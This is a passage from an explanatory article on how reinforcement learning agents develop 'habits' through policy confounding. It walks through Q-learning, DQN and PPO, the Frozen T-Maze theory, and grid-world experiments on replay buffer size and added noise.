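# Habits in reinforcement learning agents: how they form as a policy converges and why they persist when conditions change

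## Reinforcement learning, converged policies and two meanings of habit

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment to collect as much reward as it can. The environment may be a video game, a simulated robot's surroundings or a conversation with a user. Early in training the agent tries many actions. Later it settles on a way of behaving that earns reward, and from then on it mostly meets situations that this behaviour produces. It can then come to ignore information that it would need in other situations. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) called the resulting behaviour a habit and its cause policy confounding, a correlation between observations and rewards that exists only because of how the agent itself behaves. The habit does no harm while the agent stays on its usual path,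 but it causes problems when something pushes the agent off that path.

### States, actions and values

In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent stands in a vertical corridor of three cells with an exit at each end. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is the cell the agent occupies. The agent has two actions, up and down. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving by the lower exit and nothing otherwise. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run.

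The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, then under the policy "always go down" the bottom cell has a value of 1, the middle cell 0.9 and the top cell 0.81. The action-value, written $Q$, is the same discounted total if the agent takes a particular action now and follows its policy afterwards. Going up from the middle cell leads to the top cell, so its $Q$ is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. The advantage of an action is its $Q$ minus the value of the state. Going up from the middle cell has an advantage of about −0.17, and going down has an advantage of zero because it is the action the policy already takes.

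All these numbers depend on the policy as well as the corridor. If the agent instead chose its action by coin toss in every cell of the same corridor, the value of the middle cell would fall to about 0.38, and going down from it would have an advantage of about +0.22.

An agent that starts in ignorance has to estimate these numbers from experience. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry for every pair of state and action, and corrects an entry each time the agent takes that action in that state:

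$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the state the agent has reached, $\gamma$ the discount of 0.9 and $\eta$ the size of the correction. In the example that *Reinforcement Learning* traces, every entry starts at zero. The first run down the corridor sets the entry for going down from the bottom cell to 1, the second sets the entry for going down from the middle cell to 0.9, and the third sets the one for the top cell to 0.81. After three runs, the entry for going up from the middle cell is still zero, although its correct value is 0.73, because the agent last tried that move in the first run, before there was anything to learn from it. The entry is corrected only when the agent goes up again in the fourth run.

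### Where the training data come from

Q-learning is an off-policy method, which means it can learn from actions that another policy chose, including an earlier version of the agent's own. An on-policy method learns only from data that the current policy has just gathered. Research on habits repeatedly uses two algorithms, one of each kind.

The Deep Q-Network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network. It draws its training examples at random from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. The buffer discards its oldest items once it is full (*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, 2026). DQN was the first deep reinforcement learning algorithm to reach human-level play across a broad set of Atari games.

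Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network that directly outputs the probability of each action. Training makes actions with a positive estimated advantage more likely and the others less likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) describes PPO's innovation, shared with a predecessor, as limiting each update to a small change in the policy. Because PPO is on-policy, it discards its data after the update and collects more.

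A PPO agent trains on its current behaviour, while a DQN agent trains on past behaviour stored in a replay buffer. The size of the buffer determines whether it still includes the agent's early, varied behaviour.

### From exploration to a narrow path

An agent that always took the action it currently rated best might never discover a better one, so DQN agents sometimes choose at random. The share of random actions usually starts at 1 and falls to a small value such as 0.05, according to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026). In their original set-up, Suau and colleagues let it fall to zero after 20,000 steps. PPO agents get a bonus for policy entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are and is zero when the policy always makes the same choice. The bonus encourages variety but does not fix the amount.

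As exploration fades, the policy stops changing much. This stage of training is called convergence. The agent now repeats nearly the same trajectories, even if it still takes some random actions. For example, if it has two actions and chooses at random on 5% of steps, it departs from its preferred action on only one step in forty, because half of its random choices match the preferred one. Three departures in a row from a given state happen about once in 64,000 attempts, so the agent almost never visits a state that is three wrong turns from its usual path.

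Q-learning with a table provably finds the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the corrections shrink at a suitable rate. Exploration that fades slowly enough can satisfy the first condition, but an exploration schedule that reaches zero after a fixed number of steps cannot, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### The robot that came back with copies

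Suau and colleagues use an imagined office robot to illustrate what can go wrong, and *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) repeats the example. The robot has learned through reinforcement learning to fetch coffee from the coffee machine and to make copies at the printer and bring them back. It can reach the coffee machine by a direct corridor or by a longer route through the printer room, and it has settled on the corridor. When someone orders coffee while the corridor is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room and returns with copies.

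This happens because the robot never passes through the printer room on a coffee errand, so being in that room always coincides with an order for copies. The robot's own policy created this misleading cue. A robot that still wandered at random would fairly often be in the printer room with a coffee order. A misleading cue could also come from the environment, for example if the office manager happened to order coffee only on sunny days and the robot learned to go by the weather.

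Whether the robot can fall into this trap depends on how it stores what it has learned. A lookup table has one set of entries for "printer room, coffee ordered" and another for "printer room, copies ordered". When the robot stops visiting the printer room on coffee errands, the entries for that case keep whatever it learned while exploring. If it learned nothing, they hold only their starting values, which are no help. A neural network computes its output for every state from the same weights, with the location and the order among its inputs. On the converged robot's data, a network that uses only the location when the robot is in the printer room does exactly as well as one that uses both, and thousands of further updates on such data can wear away the influence of the order. Tables are not feasible for large problems, and networks are useful there precisely because they can group similar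 states together.

Suau and colleagues argue that the danger arises mainly once the agent has converged on one policy, because until then the data are varied enough to keep the order relevant. They show that a network may drop the input, but not that it must, because a network that reads the order does no worse on the converged robot's data. Experiments are needed to find out how often networks drop such inputs.

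### What psychologists mean by habit

In Suau and colleagues' sense, a habit is a shortcut that is valid only under the agent's own policy. Psychologists use the word more strictly, for an action that continues after its outcome has lost its value or has stopped depending on the action. The review *Bad habits–good goals?* gives both tests. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and experimenters then poison the food. The pressing is a habit if the rat continues and goal-directed if it stops.

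The devaluation test is harder to apply than it sounds, at least with people. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students to press keys for money and then turned one of the rewards into a loss. Three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day. The students who kept pressing tended to be those for whom the devaluation had not worked properly, sometimes because they had misunderstood the instructions. The test therefore can't easily distinguish a habitual subject from one who still wants the outcome or doesn't understand that it is now worthless.

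In both senses of habit, information that ought to change the action does not change it, but the kind of information differs. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, recall that the Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte told a press conference during the COVID-19 pandemic that people should no longer shake hands, then immediately shook a medical expert's hand. He could see the situation perfectly well, but the value of shaking hands had changed. Suau and colleagues give the example of a person who flips the light switch on leaving a room whose lights are already off. That person's goal has not changed, but they don't notice that the lights are off.

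The order that the coffee robot ignores is one of its inputs, as the state of the lights is for the person at the door. The case may look borderline at first because the order tells the robot what to fetch, but the reward rule has not changed. The robot is still rewarded for bringing what somebody ordered, and coffee has lost none of its value.

Either kind of habit can occur without the other. For example, an agent may use every input correctly but have no input that shows how much its reward is currently worth. Once it has stopped learning, it will keep working for a reward that has become worthless, because its inputs have not changed. A psychologist testing the agent would class it as habitual, even though it has taken no shortcut. From here on, "habit" without qualification means behaviour that works on the agent's usual trajectories but ignores information that would change the best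 action elsewhere.

### Four things that can change

The robot had trouble when it ended up on a different trajectory in the same environment. The route through the printer room had always been open, and what the robot should do there with a coffee order had not changed. Acting well in such states, which are possible in the training environment but which the agent's own policy rarely or never visits, is called out-of-trajectory generalization.

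Other changes require behavior the robot could not have learned in training. A wet floor changes the dynamics, because the same command to the wheels has a different effect. Repainting the walls changes the robot's camera observations, although the office works as before. If the staff start asking for a glass of water, or stop wanting coffee, the reward changes. A robot may fail on a wet floor because it has never driven on one, rather than because it ignored something during training.

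In practice these distinctions are hard to draw, because an experimenter usually has to alter something to get an agent off its path. Suau and colleagues concede that putting an obstacle in a corridor changes the dynamics, but reply that its only purpose is to force the agent onto a route that was feasible before. Where the agent fails helps to show which kind of failure it is. A robot that keeps driving into the obstacle has failed to cope with new dynamics. If it gets round the obstacle and then makes copies, the error occurs in a room that the experimenter did not change.

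### What it means for a habit to persist

Many experiments train an agent, freeze its network and then test it. The frozen robot will bring copies every time it goes through the printer room with a coffee order. In that setting, "the habit persists" means only that the learned behaviour does not suit the new situation. Psychologists deliberately create a similar condition when they test animals after devaluation. As *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains, they withhold the reward so that the animals cannot learn from it during the test.

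The claim that a habit persists is stronger when the agent is still learning, because each wrong delivery lowers the robot's reward and so tends to weaken the habit. One possible explanation for a habit that survives is that the robot seldom has the chance to unlearn it. If the corridor clears after an hour, the robot goes back to its old route and has no more coffee errands among the printers to learn from. Long training may also have made its network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call plasticity loss.

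Even an agent whose learning is unimpaired needs time to adjust to a change. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive representations* that when a route closes or a state becomes worth more or less, an agent that relies on stored values has to revise many of them, because each depends on the values of later states. In the three-cell corridor, if the lower exit stopped giving a reward, five of the six entries in the finished table would be wrong at once. The agent's next trip through that exit would correct one of them. The other four would still reflect the old reward, and would fall only as the agent kept moving between the cells.

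## How a fixed policy makes necessary information look redundant

An agent can stop using a necessary input without losing reward only if something else it observes carries the same information. In Suau and colleagues' theory, the agent's own policy creates this substitute. Their running example is a small maze in which the agent has to remember one fact at first, but no longer needs to once it has learned to solve the maze well.

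### The Frozen T-Maze

The agent starts at the left of the maze and has to reach one of two goals at the right, one green and one purple. At the start cell it sees a signal in one of the two colours. Going to the goal of that colour earns +1, and going to the other earns −1. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, so the agent does best by taking a shortest route. It always sees its location, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it.

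While the agent wanders at random, it can be in any cell after either signal, so it can't tell from its location which goal is right. Suppose it then settles on one route to each goal. After a green signal it moves up at once and follows the upper path, and after a purple one it moves down and follows the lower path. From the first move onwards, it is on the upper path only if the signal was green. An agent that forgot the signal at that point would still reach the right goal every time by continuing along its path.

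This works only if the two routes never share a cell. The maze has other shortest routes, and if the agent took two that met halfway, it would still need the signal to choose which way to turn afterwards.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO on the maze without ice, then tested them with a frozen patch in the middle that makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one, or the other way round. After slipping to the lower path, an agent that remembers a green signal can go back up and reach the green goal, but an agent that goes by its location heads for the purple goal and loses a point. The trained agents' returns fell in this test.

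### Keeping only part of the state

Suau and colleagues formalize the idea by describing each state as a list of variables and their values, which they call a factored state. In the T-Maze, the current location is not enough to predict what will happen, because two runs can reach the same cell after different signals. The list therefore contains the history of the run so far: every location $L$, every action and every value of the signal $X$, which is a dummy value everywhere except at the start.

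A state representation, written $\Phi$, keeps some of these variables and discards the others. If two states agree on everything that $\Phi$ keeps, the agent cannot tell them apart. The set $\{s\}^\Phi$ contains all the states that $\Phi$ merges with $s$. For example, a representation that kept only the starting location and the signal would merge every moment of every green run. An agent using it could identify which goal to reach but not its current location.

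A representation is Markov if what it keeps is enough to predict the reward and the next value of the representation, in every state and for every action. In symbols, if $\Phi$ merges two states $s$ and $u$, then for every action $a$ and every value $z$ that the representation might take next:

$$R(s,a)=R(u,a)$$

$$\Pr(\Phi(s')=z\mid s,a)=\Pr(\Phi(s')=z\mid u,a)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. With a Markov representation, any policy has the same expected return whether it uses the full list or only the part that $\Phi$ keeps.

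A Markov representation is minimal if removing any variable would stop it from being Markov. In the T-Maze, the minimal representation consists of the initial signal and the current location, $\langle x_0, l_t\rangle$. Past actions and past locations are superfluous, which in the theory means they belong to no minimal representation.

Suau and colleagues point out that an agent rarely visits all states, so a condition on every state may be stricter than the agent needs. They call a representation π-Markov if the two equations hold in the states that a particular policy π visits, for the actions that π takes there. The simplest case is a policy that keeps the agent where it is. The agent's state and reward never change, so it can predict both without any variables.

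Under the optimal policy in the T-Maze, the current location alone is π-Markov from the first step onwards. The start cell is different because the agent needs the signal to choose its first move, even though the location and that move are enough to predict the next location.

### Observing a location and setting it

If an observer who knows the optimal policy sees the agent reach the green goal, the observer can be sure that the reward is +1, because under this policy the agent goes there only after a green signal. If someone instead picks up the agent and puts it at the green goal, the signal may have been either colour, so the reward may be +1 or −1.

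The difference between observing a value and setting it is basic to the study of causation. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but pushing the needle down does not make rain any likelier. Judea Pearl's do-operator marks the difference in symbols: $\mathrm{do}(L)$ means that someone sets the location from outside. Suau and colleagues take this to cover every state with that location, whether or not the policy would ever lead there. In their notation, the two cases at the green goal are:

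$$R^{\pi^*}(L_8=\text{green goal})=+1 \qquad R^{\pi^*}(\mathrm{do}(L_8=\text{green goal}))=\pm 1$$

The definition of policy confounding generalizes this inequality. A policy π confounds a representation $\Phi$ if, for some states and some action, at least one of the following holds:

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s_t),a_t)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)),a_t)$$

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\Phi(s_{t+1})\mid\Phi(s_t),a_t)\neq \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\Phi(s_{t+1})\mid\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)),a_t)$$

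A confounder is a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither affects the other. In the T-Maze, the colour of the correct goal determines both the signal and the reward for reaching each goal. The policy uses the signal to choose the first move, which determines all the later locations. Location and reward therefore both depend on the colour.

The correlation can also be partial. Suppose the two signals are equally common and one in 200 arrivals at the green goal follows a purple signal. The average reward on arrival is 0.995 − 0.005 = 0.99, but if someone places the agent there regardless of the signal, the average is zero. For an agent that wanders at random, both averages are zero. As the agent settles on its routes, the gap between the average it observes and the average under intervention grows from zero to one.

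### Two results about smaller representations

Proposition 1 states that for every policy and every minimal representation, there is a π-Markov representation that needs no variables beyond those in the minimal one, and that in some cases it needs fewer. The first part holds because a representation that predicts correctly in all states also predicts correctly in the states the policy visits. The second part needs only one example, such as the T-Maze, where the location alone replaces the location and the signal.

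The proof rests on a lemma about policies that drop some actions and add no new ones, as tends to happen during training. The agent cannot then reach any new states, so the variables it needed before are still enough, and it may need fewer.

Theorem 1 shows that this saving comes from confounding by the policy, which occurs whenever a π-Markov representation uses only some of the variables in a minimal Markov one. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a representation, $\Phi^\pi$, is not confounded. The rewards it predicts in the visited states must then remain correct when someone sets its variables from outside. Setting them from outside covers every state with the same values, including states that the policy never visits, so $\Phi^\pi$ predicts rewards correctly everywhere. The same reasoning applies to transitions, so $\Phi^\pi$ is Markov. This is a contradiction, because removing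 any variable from a minimal Markov representation stops it from being Markov.

The proof requires equality in every merged state, so the averages from the previous example are not enough. If the reward were one point too high in one unvisited state and one point too low in another, the errors would cancel in the average, and an unsound representation would look sound.

The theorem is close to a restatement of the definitions. A representation that works in the visited states but not everywhere must fail in some unvisited state, and the definition of confounding describes that failure. The T-Maze example adds the less obvious point that an essential variable can become redundant under the best policy, not only under a bad one like staying in one place. Suau and colleagues argue that optimal policies are especially likely to have this effect where past actions strongly influence later states,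 because the agent's present situation then reveals a lot about how it got there.

The results also depend on a condition that training seldom meets exactly. The set of visited states shrinks only if the policy gives some action a probability of exactly zero. PPO normally leaves every action at least a small probability, so a PPO agent could in principle still reach any cell after either signal, and the location alone is then not π-Markov. The signal is still useful, but only slightly. If the agent takes the wrong path in one run out of 200, it loses at most 2 points in that run by ignoring the signal, or 0.01 points per run on average.

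### Watching the clock

A policy can also make an otherwise useless variable sufficient for predicting reward. In Suau and colleagues' "Watch the Time" example, an agent crosses a grid from a fixed start to a goal that gives a reward of +1, and has to avoid pink cells, which each carry a penalty of 0.1. It sees its location and a clock that counts its steps. The clock has no effect on rewards or movement. If the agent moved at random, predicting its reward at step ten would require knowing its location, and the time would add nothing.

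When the agent follows one fixed route and every move succeeds, it is always in the same cell at the same step, so the step number determines its location. The agent can then ignore its location and choose each move by the step number alone, for instance by turning at step four. If it were delayed by one step, it would make every later move one cell too early.

Suau and colleagues call a representation π-minimal if it is π-Markov and removing any one of its variables would make it no longer π-Markov. Their Proposition 2 shows that some policies have a π-minimal representation that contains a superfluous variable. The clock is superfluous because it belongs to no minimal representation. Theorem 1 does not cover this example, because it applies only to representations that keep part of a minimal one, and the agent has replaced the location with the clock. The inequality in the definition still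 holds, because the reward at step ten is always +1 under the fixed policy, but setting the clock to ten while the agent is elsewhere would not earn it that reward.

The proposition does not mean that an agent on a fixed route will use the clock, because the agent's location is just as good a guide. Suau and colleagues based the example on earlier findings that game-playing agents can rely on timers and other signs of progress.

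### What a shortcut saves

Suau and colleagues acknowledge that such habits can be an advantage when memory, computing power or data are limited. In the T-Maze, an agent that relies on its location can use its memory for something else after the first move. The agent may also have no alternative, because finding a Markov representation is typically intractable. And the habit does little harm if the agent rarely leaves its path. If ice appeared in one run out of 1,000 and slipping on it made the agent lose at most 2 points, the average loss would be at most 0.002 points per run.

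Other researchers have recommended comparing states relative to a single policy. The traditional standard, bisimulation, counts two states as equivalent only if every action has equivalent consequences in both. But an agent may care only about the actions its policy might take, as *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out. Castro introduced a measure for this purpose, on-policy bisimulation, in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019). If the measure finds no difference between two states, they have the same value under the given policy. According to *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022), it also reduces the complexity of learning by a factor equal to the number of actions.

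Suau and colleagues describe Castro's measure as similar to their π-Markov condition but draw the opposite conclusion, that grouping states in this way may lead to poor behaviour off the usual path. The two also differ in the T-Maze, because Castro's measure disregards actions that the policy does not take but still compares states that the policy does not visit. An agent that chooses its actions by location earns +1 from the upper path if the signal was green and −1 if it was purple, so Castro's measure would keep these two situations apart. The π-Markov condition allows the agent to merge them because one of them never occurs under its policy.

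Savings in memory and computation cannot explain the habits in the T-Maze experiments, though they may be a good reason to design an agent with such shortcuts. At every step, Suau and colleagues gave the policy network the agent's last ten observations, which always included the signal on the eight-step route. The network had two layers of 128 units whether or not it used the signal, so ignoring the signal saved no memory or computation.

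### From what suffices to what training finds

Proposition 1 guarantees that a smaller representation exists, but, as with the coffee robot, training may not find it, because an agent with the fuller representation earns just as much reward on the usual routes. Location is also not the only possible substitute for the signal. An agent could instead remember whether its first move was up (after green) or down (after purple). It would ignore the signal too, but after slipping on the ice it would still know which goal to head for. Whether an agent fails on the ice therefore depends on which sufficient representation it has learned, which the theorems do not determine.

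The argument from the theorems to an actual habit requires several more premises. One is that the agent uses a function that can ignore an input, such as a neural network. This is a design choice and is hardly in dispute.

The training data must also be narrow. Suau and colleagues support this with experiments that vary the size of the replay buffer and the amount of random action, but they do not prove it.

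Narrow data alone do not explain why an agent stops using the signal. They make the signal unnecessary during training, but a network that already uses it correctly will keep doing so unless something changes its weights in a way that reduces its reliance on the signal.

Suau and colleagues suggest that the cause is forgetting, since a network that trains repeatedly on the same few trajectories may lose what it learned from earlier ones. This is a conjecture, but one of their tests is consistent with it. They changed the remembered signal from green to purple, left the agent's other observations as they were, and measured how much the network's action probabilities changed. At the top right of the maze, the signal had a strong influence after 10,000 training steps and none by 100,000, while its influence at the start cell grew. So the agents learned to use the signal near the goal and later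 stopped. The test measures only the signal's effect on the agent's choices, so the network might still have carried the signal without acting on it.

A preference for simpler functions could have the same result. In the first version of the paper, from June 2023, Suau and colleagues wrote that an agent may exclude redundant variables if keeping them takes extra "effort". In the 2024 version, they drop that condition and write in one place that networks "will learn to ignore" variables they do not need for estimating values and optimal actions, but in another only that they may. The evidence supports the weaker wording. Neither version defines effort or shows that training penalizes it.

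*Deep SPI*, from another group (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025), shows that a similar merging of states can happen in practice, and that it can do harm even when nothing pushes the agent off its path. The paper starts from a case in which the agent visits both of the states it confuses, a common one and a rare one that it reaches with a small probability ε. In both states it nearly always takes a safe action. The alternative action earns 2 in the common state but loses 2/ε in the rare one.

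Suppose ε is 0.1, so that the loss is 20, and the agent tries the alternative once in 1,000 visits, which means it does so in the rare state only once in 10,000 visits. If the safe action is worth the same in both states, their values under the current policy differ by just 0.022, so merging them adds almost no error to the value estimates. But if the agent notices that the alternative often earns 2 and switches to it everywhere, its average result from that choice is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20, or −0.2. To do better than the safe action, it must tell the two states apart and take the alternative only in the common one. As Delgrange and colleagues point out, the agent has no incentive to learn the difference from its old policy's data.

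They then built a maze on this pattern and gave the agents raw images of it. PPO learned a single internal representation for the two cells that mattered, always took the safe move, and earned about 4.8. Their own algorithm, DeepSPI, also penalizes errors in predicting the next state and the reward, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. It represented the two cells differently and earned about 8. The maze is a toy designed to expose the problem, but the comparison shows that the environment alone does not determine whether an agent merges the states. It is also some evidence against the view that the danger arises mainly after convergence, since the merged representation kept PPO from ever reaching the better policy.

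The T-Maze does not always produce a habit either. In later experiments, Suau compared agents trained on raw action-values with agents trained on advantages. After 100,000 steps, the action-value agents largely ignored the signal except at the start of the maze, while the advantage agents used it throughout. The advantage agents also kept taking a variety of routes. The maze has several shortest routes to each goal, so an agent can perform well without settling on one fixed path to each. Unless it settles on such paths, its location does not reliably indicate what the signal was.

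## Grid-world experiments that follow agents from exploration to habit

To find out whether and when agents develop such habits in practice, Suau and colleagues trained them in three small grid worlds: the T-Maze, Key2Door and Diversion. They trained some agents in each grid with PPO and others with DQN, and averaged the results over ten training runs with different random seeds. During training, they regularly tested the agents in the original grid and in a variant that forces them off their usual path. The agents learned only from the original grid.

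The repeated tests distinguish an agent that has lost the ability to cope off its path from one that never had it, which a single test at the end could not do.

### Key2Door and Diversion

In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key at the left end of a corridor and then open a door at the right end. It sees its location but not whether it has the key. An agent that wanders at random may be anywhere in the corridor with or without the key, so it has to remember where it has been. Every training run starts at the left end. Once the agent has learned to fetch the key and go straight to the door, it always has the key by the time it reaches the third cell, so from there on it can act on its location alone.

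In the variant, the agent starts in the second-to-last cell without the key. It should go back along the corridor to fetch it, but an agent with the habit acts as if it already had the key.

Diversion has two rows of seven columns. The agent's input is eight binary digits, seven for the column and one for the row. The best route from start to goal runs along the top row. In the variant, a diversion sign in the middle forces the agent into the bottom row. An agent that ignores the row digit can't tell the rows apart, so in each column it takes the same action in both rows.

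In Diversion, an agent can come to ignore the row it is in, even though the row is part of its input at every step and the task requires no memory. In the T-Maze and Key2Door, the agent needs a fact it can no longer see, so a failure there might be specific to tasks that require memory. The training data also differ. The T-Maze signal keeps taking both values throughout training, but the row digit in Diversion stops changing once the agent keeps to the top row, so new data no longer include examples of what to do when the digit is different.

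### PPO agents lose an ability they once had

The PPO agents followed the same pattern in all three grids. Their average return at first rose in both the original grid and the variant, but it began to fall in the variant once they committed to a particular path. The return in the original grid did not show this decline. The DQN agents, by contrast, performed optimally in both versions long after they had converged.

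The DQN agents scored slightly less in the variants than in the original grid, but Suau and colleagues explain in the first version of the paper that habits did not cause this gap. The shortest route is longer in every variant, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the score, so even a perfect agent would score less there.

The paper presents these results as learning curves and gives no final scores or statistical tests in the text. The evidence for a habit is therefore the shape of the curves, especially the early rise in the variant. PPO agents that had never learned to cope off the path would not have improved in the variant before getting worse.

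A fall in return does not show which information an agent has stopped using. To find that out, Suau and colleagues used the swapped-signal test in the T-Maze, where the PPO agents learned to use the signal near the goal and later stopped. They swapped the signal from green to purple and from purple to green, and measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Before training, the effect was on a scale of millionths. Near the goal, it had already weakened by step 30,000.

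They report this test only for PPO in the T-Maze. In the other two grids, the evidence that PPO agents ignored the key or the row is the fall in return. In Key2Door, that fall could have another cause. The agent's network receives a list of recent locations, which always began at the left end of the corridor in training but begins near the door in the variant, so an agent might fail because its input is unfamiliar. But the DQN agents had the same change in input and still solved the variant, so unfamiliar input can't be the whole explanation.

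### What the replay buffer keeps

PPO and DQN differ in several ways, so comparing them does not show that the source of the data caused their results to differ. Suau later found that the training signal matters too. A better test is to compare DQN agents that differ only in replay buffer size.

The standard DQN agents had a buffer that held up to 100,000 experiences. When Suau and colleagues reduced it to the latest 10,000, the DQN agents in the T-Maze also got worse in the variant. Buffer size also affected the results in Key2Door and Diversion.

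These two buffer sizes make such a difference because of how long the agents trained. Training in the T-Maze lasted 100,000 steps, so the larger buffer never had to discard anything. The agents stopped exploring after 20,000 steps, so at the end of training a fifth of that buffer's contents still came from the exploration phase, or about 50 of the 256 examples in each training batch. The smaller buffer had discarded all of this early data by step 30,000, and for the remaining 70,000 steps the network trained only on what the agent did without random actions.

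The agents with the smaller buffer had nevertheless trained on the early data many times. DQN drew a batch every five steps, so an experience stored at step 20,000 would be drawn, on average, about 80 times by the end of training with the large buffer and about 50 times with the small one. But with the small buffer, all 50 draws fell within the next 10,000 steps. Whether a network is still training on varied data seems to matter more than how often it has done so.

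PPO keeps its data for a much shorter time. In these experiments it collected 128 steps of experience, trained on them three times and then discarded them. Once a PPO agent had settled on a path, its network trained almost entirely on data from that path.

The exact buffer sizes are somewhat uncertain. The text of the paper gives 100,000 and 10,000, and its table of settings also gives 100,000 for the larger buffer. But in plots of the same experiments in Suau's thesis, *Leveraging Factored State Representations for Enhanced Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the legends read 20,000 and 200. If the legends are right, even the larger buffer had lost all its exploration data by step 40,000, so that data can't explain why the agents continued to do well afterwards. Whichever sizes are correct, the smaller buffer led to worse results.

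Keeping an entire training run in the buffer is also practical mainly in small experiments. A run of ten million steps would need a buffer a hundred times as large. Suau and colleagues acknowledge that buffers cannot grow without limit, and suggest that researchers look for better ways to choose which experiences to keep.

### Adding random actions

An agent can also keep its data varied by continuing to act at random. Suau and colleagues trained DQN agents with the small buffer but reduced the share of random actions only to 0.1, not to zero. In the T-Maze, these agents could still cope with the ice. At a rate of 0.1, an agent takes at least one random action in 57% of eight-step stretches, so even a small buffer always contains some departures from the usual path.

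PPO has no such setting, and its entropy bonus was active in the main experiment but did not prevent the habit. Suau and colleagues therefore added noise to the training environment by replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. At that rate, the environment replaces at least one action in eight steps 83% of the time. With this noise, the PPO agents' return in the T-Maze variant no longer fell after they converged.

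Noise also changes how much the agent gains by remembering the signal. If random moves regularly push the agent onto the other path, it earns less reward during training if it forgets the signal, so training reinforces using the signal. This effect is separate from noise exposing the agent to old situations again.

Both kinds of noise improved results in Diversion, but neither solved the problem in Key2Door. Suau and colleagues do not explain why. The reason may be that the grids differ in how many wrong moves it takes to reach the test situation. In Diversion, a single move down puts the agent in the bottom row. The ice in the T-Maze has the same effect as two moves up or two moves down. In Key2Door, the agent has to get almost to the door without the key.

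A Key2Door agent may learn from a few random moves near the left end to turn back when it has missed the key. But an agent that turns back promptly rarely experiences being near the door without the key. If 10% of its actions are random and half of those lead away from the key, it makes four such moves in a row about once in 160,000 attempts, or once in 10,000 if 20% of its actions are random. The agent may therefore learn to check for the key near the left end but continue to assume that it has the key further along.

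If this explanation is right, the overall amount of randomness is a poor predictor of whether an agent will avoid habits. A designer would need to know whether random actions lead to situations where the ignored information matters. In Key2Door, starting some training runs in the middle of the corridor without the key would put the agent in such a situation, but Suau and colleagues did not test this.

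### What early exploration does and does not achieve

All the agents explored at first, including those that later developed habits. The DQN agents took about 10,000 random actions during the first 20,000 steps. By exploring, the agents discovered how to earn the reward. The PPO agents' return in the variants rose early on, which suggests that they also learned from exploring how to cope in places they later stopped visiting.

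But exploration did not make this knowledge permanent. A longer exploration phase would probably only postpone the habit, unless its data stayed in the buffer. This is an inference, since Suau and colleagues did not vary the length of the phase in isolation.

Data from early exploration can also mislead an agent, because acting at random is itself a policy and can produce misleading correlations. Suau and colleagues suggest that this may be one cause of a problem that Nikishin and colleagues described in 2022, in which agents that train heavily on early data from a fixed random policy have trouble improving later. They do not test this hypothesis.

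Exploration that never ends also has a drawback, which Suau and colleagues illustrate with the cliff-walking example from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. An agent has to walk from one end of a cliff to the other, and falling off carries a large penalty. The shortest route runs right along the edge. It is the best route for an agent that never takes a wrong step, but not for one that continues to act at random. For example, if 10% of the agent's actions are random and a quarter of those take it over the edge, it will fall on about 22% of ten-step walks.

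An agent that keeps exploring at this rate does better on a longer route further from the edge. The random actions cause occasional accidents, and they also change which route is best. If a designer adds enough noise to prevent a habit, the agent may learn to solve a different problem.

Some real systems cannot take random actions because they have to stay within safe limits. If the agent trains in a simulator, its designers can vary the simulated environment instead, as Suau and colleagues did for PPO. Accidents in the simulator do no real harm, but too much variation can still change the best policy.

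### From small grids to larger tasks

In a small grid, the experimenters know every state and which information the agent needs in each. Suau and colleagues could therefore design tests that an agent fails if it ignores a particular fact. They could also change one part of the training at a time. The buffer experiment is good evidence of cause and effect because the task and the learning method stayed the same, and shrinking the buffer made the agents perform worse when they were off their usual path.

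These experiments cannot show how common such habits are in larger tasks. Suau and colleagues designed the grids as teaching examples with a shortcut available, and they say the extent of the problem in more realistic settings is beyond the paper's scope. They do argue that the failure of standard methods in such simple tasks is worrying. A larger task might offer more shortcuts, but its usual trajectories might also vary more, which would make each shortcut less reliable.

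The grids also gave the agents separate inputs, such as one digit for the row. In his thesis, Suau notes that such variables may not be available in many practical problems. An agent that learns from camera images has to work out its position from thousands of pixels, and it is hard to predict from Diversion whether it would lose track of one part of that information as easily. Suau also warns against assuming that results from the thesis's synthetic environments extend to the real world.

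The first version of the paper, the thesis and the 2024 paper all report the same experiments, so they count as one result. Suau and colleagues ran the experiments on a laptop processor, so repeating them takes little computing power. In his 2025 paper, Suau cites five other studies as evidence of policy confounding. Three of them predate the grid-world experiments and concern video games and simulated robots, so they are not replications, though they may support the general idea. The maze experiment by Delgrange and colleagues is independent, but their PPO agent visited both of the states it confused, so the experiment does not test what happens when an agent stops visiting one of them.

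## How the training signal affects whether an agent ignores a cause

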